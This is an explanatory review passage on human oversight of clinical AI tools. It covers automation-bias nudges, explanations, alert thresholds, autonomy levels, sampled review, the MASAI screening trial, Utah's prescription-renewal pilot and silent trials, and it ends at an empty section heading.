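A nudge changes how people see a choice without removing any of the options. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted as a preprint in June. All 72 physicians had already trained in using AI. Each assessed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of the cases.

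The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of the advice on that case, averaged from three AI models of different families and shown as a percentage and a traffic light.

The trial's registry record, listed under the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, gives the planned rule for each colour. The light is red if the models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90 percent and the three models give confidence ratings of 95, 90 and 70 percent, the average is 85 percent and the physician sees a red light. Even a green light comes with a standard safety warning.

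Reviewers graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the same team's earlier trial had found that trained physicians still did much worse with flawed advice. A cue at the moment of decision seems to help in a way that training alone does not.

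The interval is wide, though, and the benefit could be small. The 7.6-point gain is also an average over all six cases, so we can't tell how much of it came from catching errors. Some may have come from physicians trusting sound advice more readily when the light was favourable.

The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two cues, since the same physicians saw both. The traffic light may account for most of the effect. A general accuracy figure might even backfire, as it possibly did in the heart-sound experiment.

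The study tested the signal on planted errors. In a clinic, the errors would be the AI's own, and other models might share them because they learned from similar material. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, the same model that gave the advice. If all three made the same mistake, the light could turn green on a wrong diagnosis and make it more persuasive. A hospital would need to test the signal on real mistakes before relying on it.

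### When explanations help and when they persuade

An explanation should let a clinician check how the AI reached its answer and reject the answer if the reasoning is poor. But a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer sound right.

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and, for some cases, predictions from a deliberately biased AI. The biased predictions reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73 percent. When the researchers added images that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind each prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

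Language models can explain their outputs in words, which might be easier to check than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats, with its errors left in.

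| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

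The list of five diagnoses did worst, even though doctors normally draw up several possible diagnoses themselves to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses that are not on it.

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results overall, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with a diagnosis alone, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30 percent of the time in both cases. The overall results were probably better partly because GPT-4 gave more correct answers when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step.

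Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. Step-by-step reasoning still did better when they adjusted for whether the AI was right, but they found no significant benefit when they compared only the cases on which every format was right or every format was wrong. The figures for wrong diagnoses also rest on very few cases, since GPT-4 was right on 80 percent of the 20 cases in the step-by-step format, which left four errors for radiologists to catch.

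Reviews of the wider literature also report mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but occasionally led clinicians to accept more wrong advice. Of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and signals of the AI's certainty were among the features that helped. Three of those 11 still found over-reliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

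Clinicians who doubt an AI recommendation may still follow it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them, possibly because they had no easy way to check them. An uncertainty display that reads "70 percent" doesn't help with checking either if the clinician doesn't know what to look at next.

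The most useful explanations probably contain claims that a clinician can check against the patient's record. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI stated that a patient had a fever. A participating clinician saw that the temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and told the AI that it was wrong. The clinician could do this because the claim was specific and the case included the measurement. A general statement that the symptoms "suggest infection" would have been much harder to refute.

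An uncertainty display also has to be calibrated, meaning its percentages match how often the AI is right. Of 100 diagnoses marked 90 percent certain, about 90 should be correct. If only 60 are, the display encourages clinicians to trust diagnoses they should question. Language models can sound equally confident about right and wrong answers, so a hospital can't judge calibration from the wording of the answers.

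### How many alerts should a sepsis tool raise?

Some tools raise an alert only when a patient's calculated risk is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also causes more false alerts. A review of 41 studies, cited by Karraz and Shahin, found that alert overload and disruption to work were the most common obstacles to using decision support in primary care.

For example, a hospital might use a tool to look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, among 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have it. The hospital can choose between two alert thresholds, which differ in sensitivity and in specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom the tool raises no alert.

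| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 65% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Correct alerts | 16 | 13 |
| False alerts | 98 | About 29 |
| All alerts | 114 | About 42 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 31% |
| Patients with sepsis missed | 4 | 7 |

At the lower threshold, the tool flags 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis (80 percent) and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980 (10 percent), so only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14 percent, are correct. At the higher threshold, staff receive about 42 alerts and 31 percent are correct, but the tool misses three more patients with sepsis.

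The higher threshold therefore spares staff about 23 false alerts for each additional patient it misses. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much a delay harms a patient with sepsis, and on the blood tests, unnecessary antibiotics and time away from other patients that each false alert causes. An engineer can calculate what each threshold would do, but how much weight to give a missed patient is a clinical judgement.

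The right alert threshold may also differ between wards. Intensive care nurses watch patients closely and may well notice sepsis without an alert, but on a general ward at night, the alert may be the only early warning. A vendor that sets one threshold for every customer is making a clinical decision for all of them, perhaps without knowing it.

The choice of threshold also depends on how often staff act on alerts. Suppose they act on 90 percent of alerts at the higher threshold but only 70 percent at the lower one, because so many of those are false. On average, they would then respond to 11.7 of the 13 correct alerts at the higher threshold and 11.2 of the 16 at the lower one, so the more sensitive setting would help slightly fewer patients. These response rates are invented, and a hospital would need to measure its own, but they show why sensitivity alone is a poor guide to how many patients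 benefit.

A hospital can also use both thresholds, dividing the 114 alerts into about 42 for high-risk patients above the higher threshold and 72 for moderate-risk patients between the two. Only three of those 72 patients, about 4 percent, have sepsis. Interrupting a nurse 72 times to find three patients is hard to justify, but a doctor could review the 72 names as a list on the next round. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses coloured alerts to separate urgent warnings from milder ones.

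One risk of tiers is that staff may assume patients on the routine list are safe. They may be even less concerned about the four patients with sepsis who are on neither list. The design should make clear that a low score does not rule out sepsis and that staff should respond to a patient who worries them, whatever the tool shows.

### An easy way to disagree

A disagreement is most informative when it is recorded while the clinician still remembers the reason for it. A good form would therefore sit beside the output and take only a few seconds to complete. For the head CT tool, a radiologist might press "disagree" and choose from "old finding", "image artefact", "normal anatomy" or "other", with an optional line of text. The software would automatically store the scan, the output and the tool's version.

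A clinician's reason for changing a reading matters because the same change can have very different causes. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's. When they changed the rating itself, their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

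A form that asks for reasons only when a clinician rejects an output would not record why clinicians accept outputs. It would miss the difference between a trainee who looks again and sees a missed lump, which is a good use of the AI, and one who feels more certain because the AI agrees but has learned nothing new about the image. It would also make rejecting an output more work than accepting it, adding to the incentives that already discourage clinicians from objecting. A hospital could reduce this imbalance by occasionally asking clinicians why they accepted an output too.

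Rejections also need checking against the final diagnosis. In the ear study, clinicians rejected the AI's answer 104 times, but only 33 of those cases ended in a correct diagnosis. A committee that counted each rejection as an AI error would have badly misjudged the tool. Neither study tested whether recording a reason makes clinicians better at noticing errors, so the stronger argument for such a form is the useful data it produces.

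### What clinicians change when they help to build a tool

The people who use a tool can often see problems that its developers can't. Participatory design involves these users in development through interviews, workshops, prototypes and tests. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies in which clinical staff took part in developing or evaluating AI tools.

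Clinicians in these studies influenced the data and the model as well as the interface. In six studies, they helped to identify which variables were relevant enough in practice to train the model on. In others, they labelled data or flagged incomplete records, coding problems and patient groups that the data barely covered. They also helped to design explanations and displays, and adapted tools to the order in which staff work. Several projects changed the system's logic or interface after clinicians pointed out that it did not match how they reason about patients.

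But developers mostly kept control of the model and the algorithm. Clinicians often joined to comment on a prototype, after the tool's purpose and main assumptions had been set. Few projects involved them throughout. Most did not explicitly discuss fairness or bias with them, although clinicians might know which patients a model is likely to work poorly for.

The sepsis example shows why this timing matters. A nurse who tests a finished alert can say that the text is too long or the colour is confusing. But whether the hospital should accept three more missed patients in return for 72 fewer alerts depends on what the tool is for, and Rambach and colleagues found that clinicians had limited influence over such goals.

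Nurses might be especially useful in that discussion, since they provide most direct patient care and would often answer the alerts. They took part in many of the studies, but less often than physicians. Rambach and colleagues warn that a tool built mainly around physicians' knowledge may leave out what nurses observe at the bedside, such as subtle changes in behaviour. Electronic records often capture these observations poorly, so they may be missing from the data of a model trained only on those records.

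The review by Rambach and colleagues can't establish that participation makes clinicians better at catching wrong outputs. It included projects that merely consulted clinicians, and many publications described the process too briefly to trace a design decision to a workshop. Many projects also tested only prototypes, with small groups at one site. Rambach and colleagues caution that participation can be symbolic, with developers using feedback to justify decisions they have already made.

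Most of these projects designed tools for making decisions, which is a somewhat different job from overseeing an AI. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with psychologists and computer scientists who checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate there, or to look closely at borderline cases.

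In a study of AI grading by Faas and colleagues, participants who designed their own oversight interface asked for a clear account of their responsibilities, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a meaningful part in the work, and a way to exchange views with other overseers. Grading is much less dangerous than medicine, and the study did not test whether the designs helped people catch more errors. Still, a radiologist with a long worklist faces a similar choice about where to look most closely, and a tool that shows where it tends to fail would make that easier.

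Clinicians need time to contribute to any of this. Lack of time was a frequent obstacle in the projects Rambach and colleagues reviewed, and only five of the 37 reported paying participants or giving them protected time. Without such support, participants tend to be people who control their own schedules, which probably favours senior doctors over the ward nurses who would have to answer the alerts.

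## Which clinical decisions should wait for a person, and which can be supervised in bulk?

Clinicians' attention is limited. A hospital can have a clinician approve every AI output, or let the software act alone on some tasks and check its work in aggregate. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as systems become more autonomous. Several recent papers propose answers, and a Swedish screening trial and a prescription pilot in Utah provide some numbers.

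### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes five levels of clinical autonomy, A0 to A4. Each level applies to a specific task and action within a specific workflow, so the same product can be at different levels for different jobs. The hypothetical examples below concern a patient who takes lisinopril, a common medicine for high blood pressure.

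| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Supplies information | Shows the patient's recent blood pressure and kidney tests |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends an action | Suggests raising the dose from 10 to 20 mg, and the doctor writes the order |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action for a person to authorise | Fills in the order for 20 mg, which goes to the pharmacy once the doctor signs |
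| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts alone within fixed limits | Renews the existing 10 mg prescription for 90 days if the patient meets set criteria |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts | Changes the dose over several months as home readings come in, and orders blood tests |

Liu and Liu draw one boundary between A1 and A2, where the software starts to prepare actions that a computer can execute. They require a person to give explicit, informed authorisation for each case before the action goes ahead. The doctor decides at both levels, but at A1 the doctor has to write an order to follow the advice, whereas at A2 the doctor only has to sign, and disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Since doctors often accept wrong advice in experiments, more wrong orders would probably get through at A2.

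Delegation begins at the other boundary, between A2 and A3. From A3 upwards, the software can act without anyone approving that case at the time. People are then no longer in the loop for the single case, though they can still be over the loop if they set the limits and watch the results. At A3, a software mistake is enough to send a wrong order to the pharmacy, whereas at A2 the doctor would also have to miss the mistake.

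Under this scheme, a hospital could keep a task at A1 or A2 indefinitely. If it does delegate, Liu and Liu want a written record of what the system may do and under what conditions, and a safety case that links this authority to evidence from the site where the system runs. When a condition fails, the system should withhold the action or drop to a lower level of autonomy. For example, software that renews lisinopril should stop doing so on its own if it no longer receives kidney test results. The scheme is conceptual, and Liu and Liu acknowledge that independent evaluators still need to test whether different people would assign the same system to the same level.

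### How to choose a level

Whether a decision should wait for a person or can be supervised in bulk depends mainly on how severe an error could be, whether people can reverse it, how easily they would notice it, and how good the evidence is for that use. Liu and Liu's *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026) develops a similar test for AI that takes part in physical care, such as repositioning a patient. It argues that a system must first show competence, and that its authority should then depend on how well people can recover from a plausible failure. They should be able to detect the failure, interrupt the action, and reverse or treat the result, and the possible damage should be limited.

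The same test is useful for prescriptions. An unnecessary 90-day renewal of lisinopril usually does little harm, and a doctor can cancel it. But a patient whose kidneys are getting worse may feel well, so the problem may go unnoticed until the next blood test. Lisinopril can also seriously harm a fetus, and cancelling the prescription later would not undo that. A hospital could reasonably let software handle most renewals, provided it checks for recent kidney tests and possible pregnancy and sends uncertain cases to a doctor. An order to start a strong blood thinner should wait for a person, because a wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed.

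*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* turns such judgements into approval thresholds that define which actions an AI agent may carry out automatically, which a clinician must confirm and which the agent must escalate. Its low-risk actions include monitoring laboratory values and identifying missing tests. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, published a framework for AI agents with clinical functions. As Kallur summarises it in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, a system should be given clinical authority on the basis of evidence and keep it on the basis of performance. A hospital could therefore take back a task it had delegated.

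Whether a decision should wait for a person depends on how the harm from wrong actions compares with the harm from delay, including the delay that other patients suffer while clinicians check routine outputs. A patient who waits a week for a prescription renewal may run out of pills. An automated insulin system can cause a dangerous overdose, but it adjusts the dose every few minutes and no doctor could approve each change, so its designers have to rely on dose limits and alarms instead.

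### Checking 87 outputs instead of 600

Suppose an AI system produces 600 summaries of patient records a day, and a clinician needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 20 hours a day, more than two full-time jobs. The hospital could instead have clinicians check the riskiest 60 and a random 27 of the other 540. These 87 checks would take 2.9 hours.

Checking the riskiest 60 catches errors before they reach patients. The random sample is for estimating how often the remaining outputs are wrong. It covers 5 percent of those outputs, so on average it catches only 5 percent of their errors.

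The number of errors that get through depends heavily on the method for choosing the riskiest outputs. Suppose 30 of the 600 are wrong and reviewers recognise every error they see.

| What clinicians check | Time | Errors caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 outputs | 20 hours | 30 |
| 60 riskiest plus 27 random, if the riskiest 60 contain 18 of the errors | 2.9 hours | 18.6 |
| 60 "riskiest" plus 27 random, if the ranking is no better than chance | 2.9 hours | 4.4 |

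With the good ranking, about 11 errors a day still get through. That may be acceptable for summaries that a doctor will compare with the record anyway, but it would be unacceptable for chemotherapy doses. The ranking should not depend only on the AI's confidence, because its confident errors would fall into the pool that clinicians rarely check. A hospital could add other signs of risk, such as missing test results or a dangerous drug.

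The random sample reveals the error rate slowly. If 12 of the 540 lower-ranked outputs are wrong each day, the daily sample of 27 will contain no errors on more than half of days. After 20 days, clinicians will have checked 540 sampled outputs and found about 12 errors, which puts the error rate at roughly 1 to 4 percent. They would notice a total breakdown on the first day, but a doubling of the error rate could take weeks to confirm. Supervision in bulk therefore also needs monitoring for drift, but *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found little mature evidence from monitoring systems in routine care.

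Reviewers who check everything also miss errors. If they notice 60 percent, as in the earlier worked example, they catch 18 of the 30 errors in 20 hours. If clinicians instead spend ten minutes on each of the 87 outputs, and the extra time lets them notice 95 percent of the errors in those outputs, the good ranking lets them catch about 18 in 14.5 hours. These rates are invented, but a hospital that replaces hurried review of everything with careful review of a well-chosen part may lose less safety than the number of unchecked outputs suggests.

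### One radiologist or two?

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested this kind of selection in Sweden's public breast screening programme. The researchers randomised women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to reading with AI support. In the second group, the AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

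*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with AI support (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it). Their reading workload fell by 44 percent, and false positives did not rise significantly. If workload means the number of readings, 100 women needed about 112 readings instead of 200, so about one examination in eight got a second reader.

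Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more does not prove that a programme misses fewer dangerous ones. The final results therefore included interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Their rate was 12 percent lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to test whether the rate was unacceptably higher with AI support, and it was not. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

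These results are reassuring after the small eye-tracking study in which AI prompts made readers much worse at finding the cancers the AI had missed. If that effect had been as large in routine screening and nothing had offset it, interval cancers should have increased.

At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial does not show that software can clear mammograms alone. In Liu and Liu's terms, the AI had delegated authority (A3) to assign the second reader, but its role in finding cancer was advisory (A1). The researchers delegated the decision that was easier to recover from, because a woman with a wrongly low score lost a second reader but still had the first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the AI also gave the radiologists decision support as they read, so the trial cannot separate the effect of this support from that of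 sorting examinations by risk.

The MASAI evidence also comes from one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. The later comparison of versions found that 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1 percent of cancers that radiologists found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 percent. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0 and 44.5 percent, so under MASAI's rule most of these women would have had only one reader with either version. A second reader might not have helped all of them, because some interval cancers are not yet visible at screening. Installing an update changes which women get a second reader, so a hospital should check the effect before relying on the old trial.

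A programme can also use AI to add scrutiny. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and any examination above a set AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects the radiologists' independent judgement but saves them no reading time.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot goes further than MASAI because the state plans to let AI complete a clinical action alone. Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the AI to authorise 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs on an approved list. This permission lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to another 12. The AI may not start a new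 drug or change a treatment plan.

Patients first verify their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the software checks the prescription against a national database. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. It must also report every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of these a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

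According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), the pilot covers 190 medicines and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and the AI then handles that class autonomously. The state describes a more gradual process with three phases of review. In the first, a practitioner authorises every renewal (A2 in Liu and Liu's scheme).

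TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 percent. They considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent too cautious.

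This means that for every 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 prescriptions without information that a doctor wanted and sent about 87 patients to a doctor unnecessarily. Most of those 65 patients would probably have come to no harm. About three months into the pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate at most. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

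The 91 percent is not a measure of the AI's accuracy, because the doctors judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered and could have missed a problem its questions didn't cover. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and that the state had begun an independent review.

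A batch of 250 is also too small to rule out rare but serious errors. If the AI made a dangerous error in one renewal out of 500, reviewers would have a 61 percent chance of finding none in the first 250. Even if they found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The batch can reveal common faults, but the state would need to keep sampling renewals after it reduces review, and to track what happens to patients.

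Doctronic's initial evidence came from treating new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another 90 days. Its application cites a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. The first phase of the pilot is a better test of the AI's renewal decisions than this study.

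As of July 2026, doctors still reviewed every renewal, though Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt to the pilot, because automatic renewals could miss side effects and drug interactions. The head of the board said he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news. None of the five AI specialists who oversaw it was a doctor. Whether to accept 65 incomplete checks for quicker renewals is partly a clinical judgement, so doctors should help decide when the review stops.

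### Are a person and an AI better together?

The argument for having a person review each output depends on the person improving the result. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so they provide little evidence of how current systems perform, but improvements in AI would increase the number of tasks on which the combination does worse than the AI alone.

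Later medical evidence fits this pattern fairly well. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone scored slightly higher. In mammography, AI usually improves radiologists' performance modestly. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a reader study in which AI support raised sensitivity from 83 to 86 percent and specificity from 77 to 79 percent without slowing reading. It also cites a review in which AI alone did better than radiologists in reader studies, but only about as well as the original readings in real screening groups. Reader studies may therefore make the AI look better than it would be in practice.

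If a reviewer makes a good system slightly worse on average, the hospital may do better to divide the cases between them. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that an AI should act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support a clinician on the rest. Suppose an AI is right in 98 percent of 700 routine cases and 70 percent of 300 unusual ones, while a doctor is right in 92 percent and 85 percent. The AI alone gets 896 cases right and the doctor alone gets 899. If the AI takes the routine cases and the doctor takes the unusual ones, with neither reviewing the other's work, they get 941 right.

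This approach works only if the hospital can tell routine cases from unusual ones in advance. It also counts every error equally, though a hospital might accept a few more harmless errors to avoid one death. If the AI malfunctions, as in the heart-sound experiment, nobody is there to reject its answers in the routine cases.

### Does every patient need access to human review?

Some hospital leaders say people cannot review everything AI produces. In *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* (Becker's Hospital Review), Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care says a human in the loop is not feasible or necessary in every instance, since doctors will not check every AI summary and citation. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine adds that people are very bad at staying vigilant over algorithms and that "there are not enough humans." Both also worry about the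 work AI findings create. A tool that flags possible heart disease on thousands of scans increases demand for ultrasounds and appointments, and Pfeffer wants hospitals to calculate that demand before they switch the tool on.

A viewpoint in *JAMA*, reported in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, goes much further and predicts that in cognitive medical work, AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors alone or doctors with AI. Its authors include the head of an AI health company and a venture capitalist. The prediction is about future care and does not justify removing reviewers from any system in use now.

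Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the Exam* argues that some clinical decisions must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes, because an exam can show that a system performs like a doctor but not that it can be held accountable like one. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, make human override a structural requirement for diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa. They argue that patients have a right to know when an AI is assessing them, to refuse it and to seek human review.

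Brown and Yamoah describe clinics in Tanzania that have used software to look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The software is valuable mainly because it works where there are no trained readers, so a rule that a radiologist must approve every X-ray could end screening in those clinics. But they also report that patients are not told about the AI or its error rate, and have no formal way to ask for a person to check the result. A patient with a false negative may go home untreated and infect others.

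The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because access to human review does not require review of every output. A clinic could tell patients about the software and send an X-ray to a remote radiologist when a patient asks. But requests alone would miss many errors, since a patient told they do not have tuberculosis has little reason to appeal. The clinic would also need to send a random sample of negative X-rays to the radiologist and call patients back when the radiologist finds disease.

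Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, suggests a similar compromise for hospitals, in which AI prepares low-risk, routine work for clinicians and the workflow deliberately slows them down before high-risk steps. For lisinopril, clinicians could quickly review a batch of prepared renewals but decide on each dose increase separately, with the latest kidney results on the screen.

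## What can data reveal that a clinician judging one patient cannot see?

Records from many patients can show that an AI tool has become less accurate, that it works badly for one group of patients, or that the data it receives have changed. A clinician who sees only their own patients can rarely distinguish these problems from chance.

Suppose the head CT tool used to catch 90 percent of bleeds and now catches 75 percent. A radiologist who reads four scans with a real bleed each month has a 32 percent chance of seeing no misses (0.75⁴) and a 42 percent chance of seeing exactly one (4 × 0.25 × 0.75³), which makes a 74 percent chance of seeing at most one. Before the decline, that chance was 95 percent, so most months look much the same to this radiologist as before. This assumes the radiologist finds every bleed the tool misses.

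At a hospital with 200 bleeds a month, the expected number of misses has risen from 20 to 50. At the old miss rate, the standard deviation, which measures how much the monthly count varies by chance, was √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. An increase of 30 is therefore about seven standard deviations, which practically never happens by chance.

A small hospital with 20 bleeds a month would find the problem harder to detect. Its expected misses would rise from two a month to five, which is only about two standard deviations above normal. If it investigates only when the count reaches three standard deviations above normal, it has a 21 percent chance of noticing the problem in any one month and would take almost five months on average. It could notice sooner by pooling its results with other hospitals that use the same version of the tool.

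### A miss counts only if someone finds it

The hospital can count 50 misses only if it collects the final diagnoses of patients the tool did not flag. If it follows up only the flagged patients, it never records a miss, and the tool's sensitivity appears to be 100 percent before and after the fault.

The problem would barely show in other figures. If the 200 bleeds occur among 4,000 scans and the tool wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 3,800, the total number of flags falls from 370 to 340 a month, and the positive predictive value from 49 to 44 percent. A reviewer could easily mistake both changes for the effect of a month with slightly fewer bleeds.

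Partial follow-up can still reveal a fall in sensitivity, provided that the hospital keeps finding about the same share of misses. If it learns of half the misses, it measures a sensitivity of 95 percent before the fault and 86 percent afterwards, although both figures overstate the tool's true sensitivity.

Finding missed diagnoses takes deliberate work. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that would clear X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of those the AI calls normal. It argues that adverse event reports are not enough, because staff typically report few problems with medical devices. A hospital can also track patients who return. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, describes a service that did this alongside second readings by consultants and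 an investigation of the causes of errors.

### Testing a tool before anyone uses its output

Data controls should start with the training data, from which a model can learn something useless, such as which hospital took an X-ray. If one hospital has much more pneumonia than another, a model that recognises the hospital's images will score well on these data without recognising pneumonia, and will do worse elsewhere. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which such differences between hospitals partly explained a model's apparent performance.

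Someone also has to check what the labels mean. A "sepsis" label may come from a doctor's diagnosis, a billing code or a rule applied to laboratory results, and a model trained on billing codes partly learns how the hospital bills.

Even a model with good training data may fail on today's patients. A silent trial checks for this by running the model on current patients while hiding its output from the people who treat them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery.

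The team measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.90 on test data from the original collection but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged all 136 obstructed kidneys, a sensitivity of 100 percent that would have looked excellent if reported alone, but it also flagged all 387 of the others.

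The infants in the silent trial were younger than those in the training data, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Kwong and colleagues gave the model each infant's age and the side of the kidney, but this barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The training images were processed JPEGs, whereas the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

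The researchers had found this fix by experimenting on the silent trial's data, so they needed new patients to test it fairly. In a second silent trial, the AUC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on whether the model used the patient's age and the side of the kidney. They also compared results by sex, kidney side, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was above 90 percent in every group, but specificity varied much more.

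A doctor looking at one infant's scan would have had little reason to suspect the file format. The trial exposed the fault before the model's output could lead to unnecessary tests for any infant. But a silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to the output, including any automation bias or alert fatigue.

The length of a silent trial also matters, since a short one may miss seasonal changes. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* tested a model for six months on 1,052 admissions and compared its hidden predictions with how long the children stayed. There are no formal guidelines for running such a trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global review led by the university's researchers found that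 methods varied widely and that some trials measured things of no clinical use. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor what its silent trial measured, and on whose patients.

### What to watch once the tool is live

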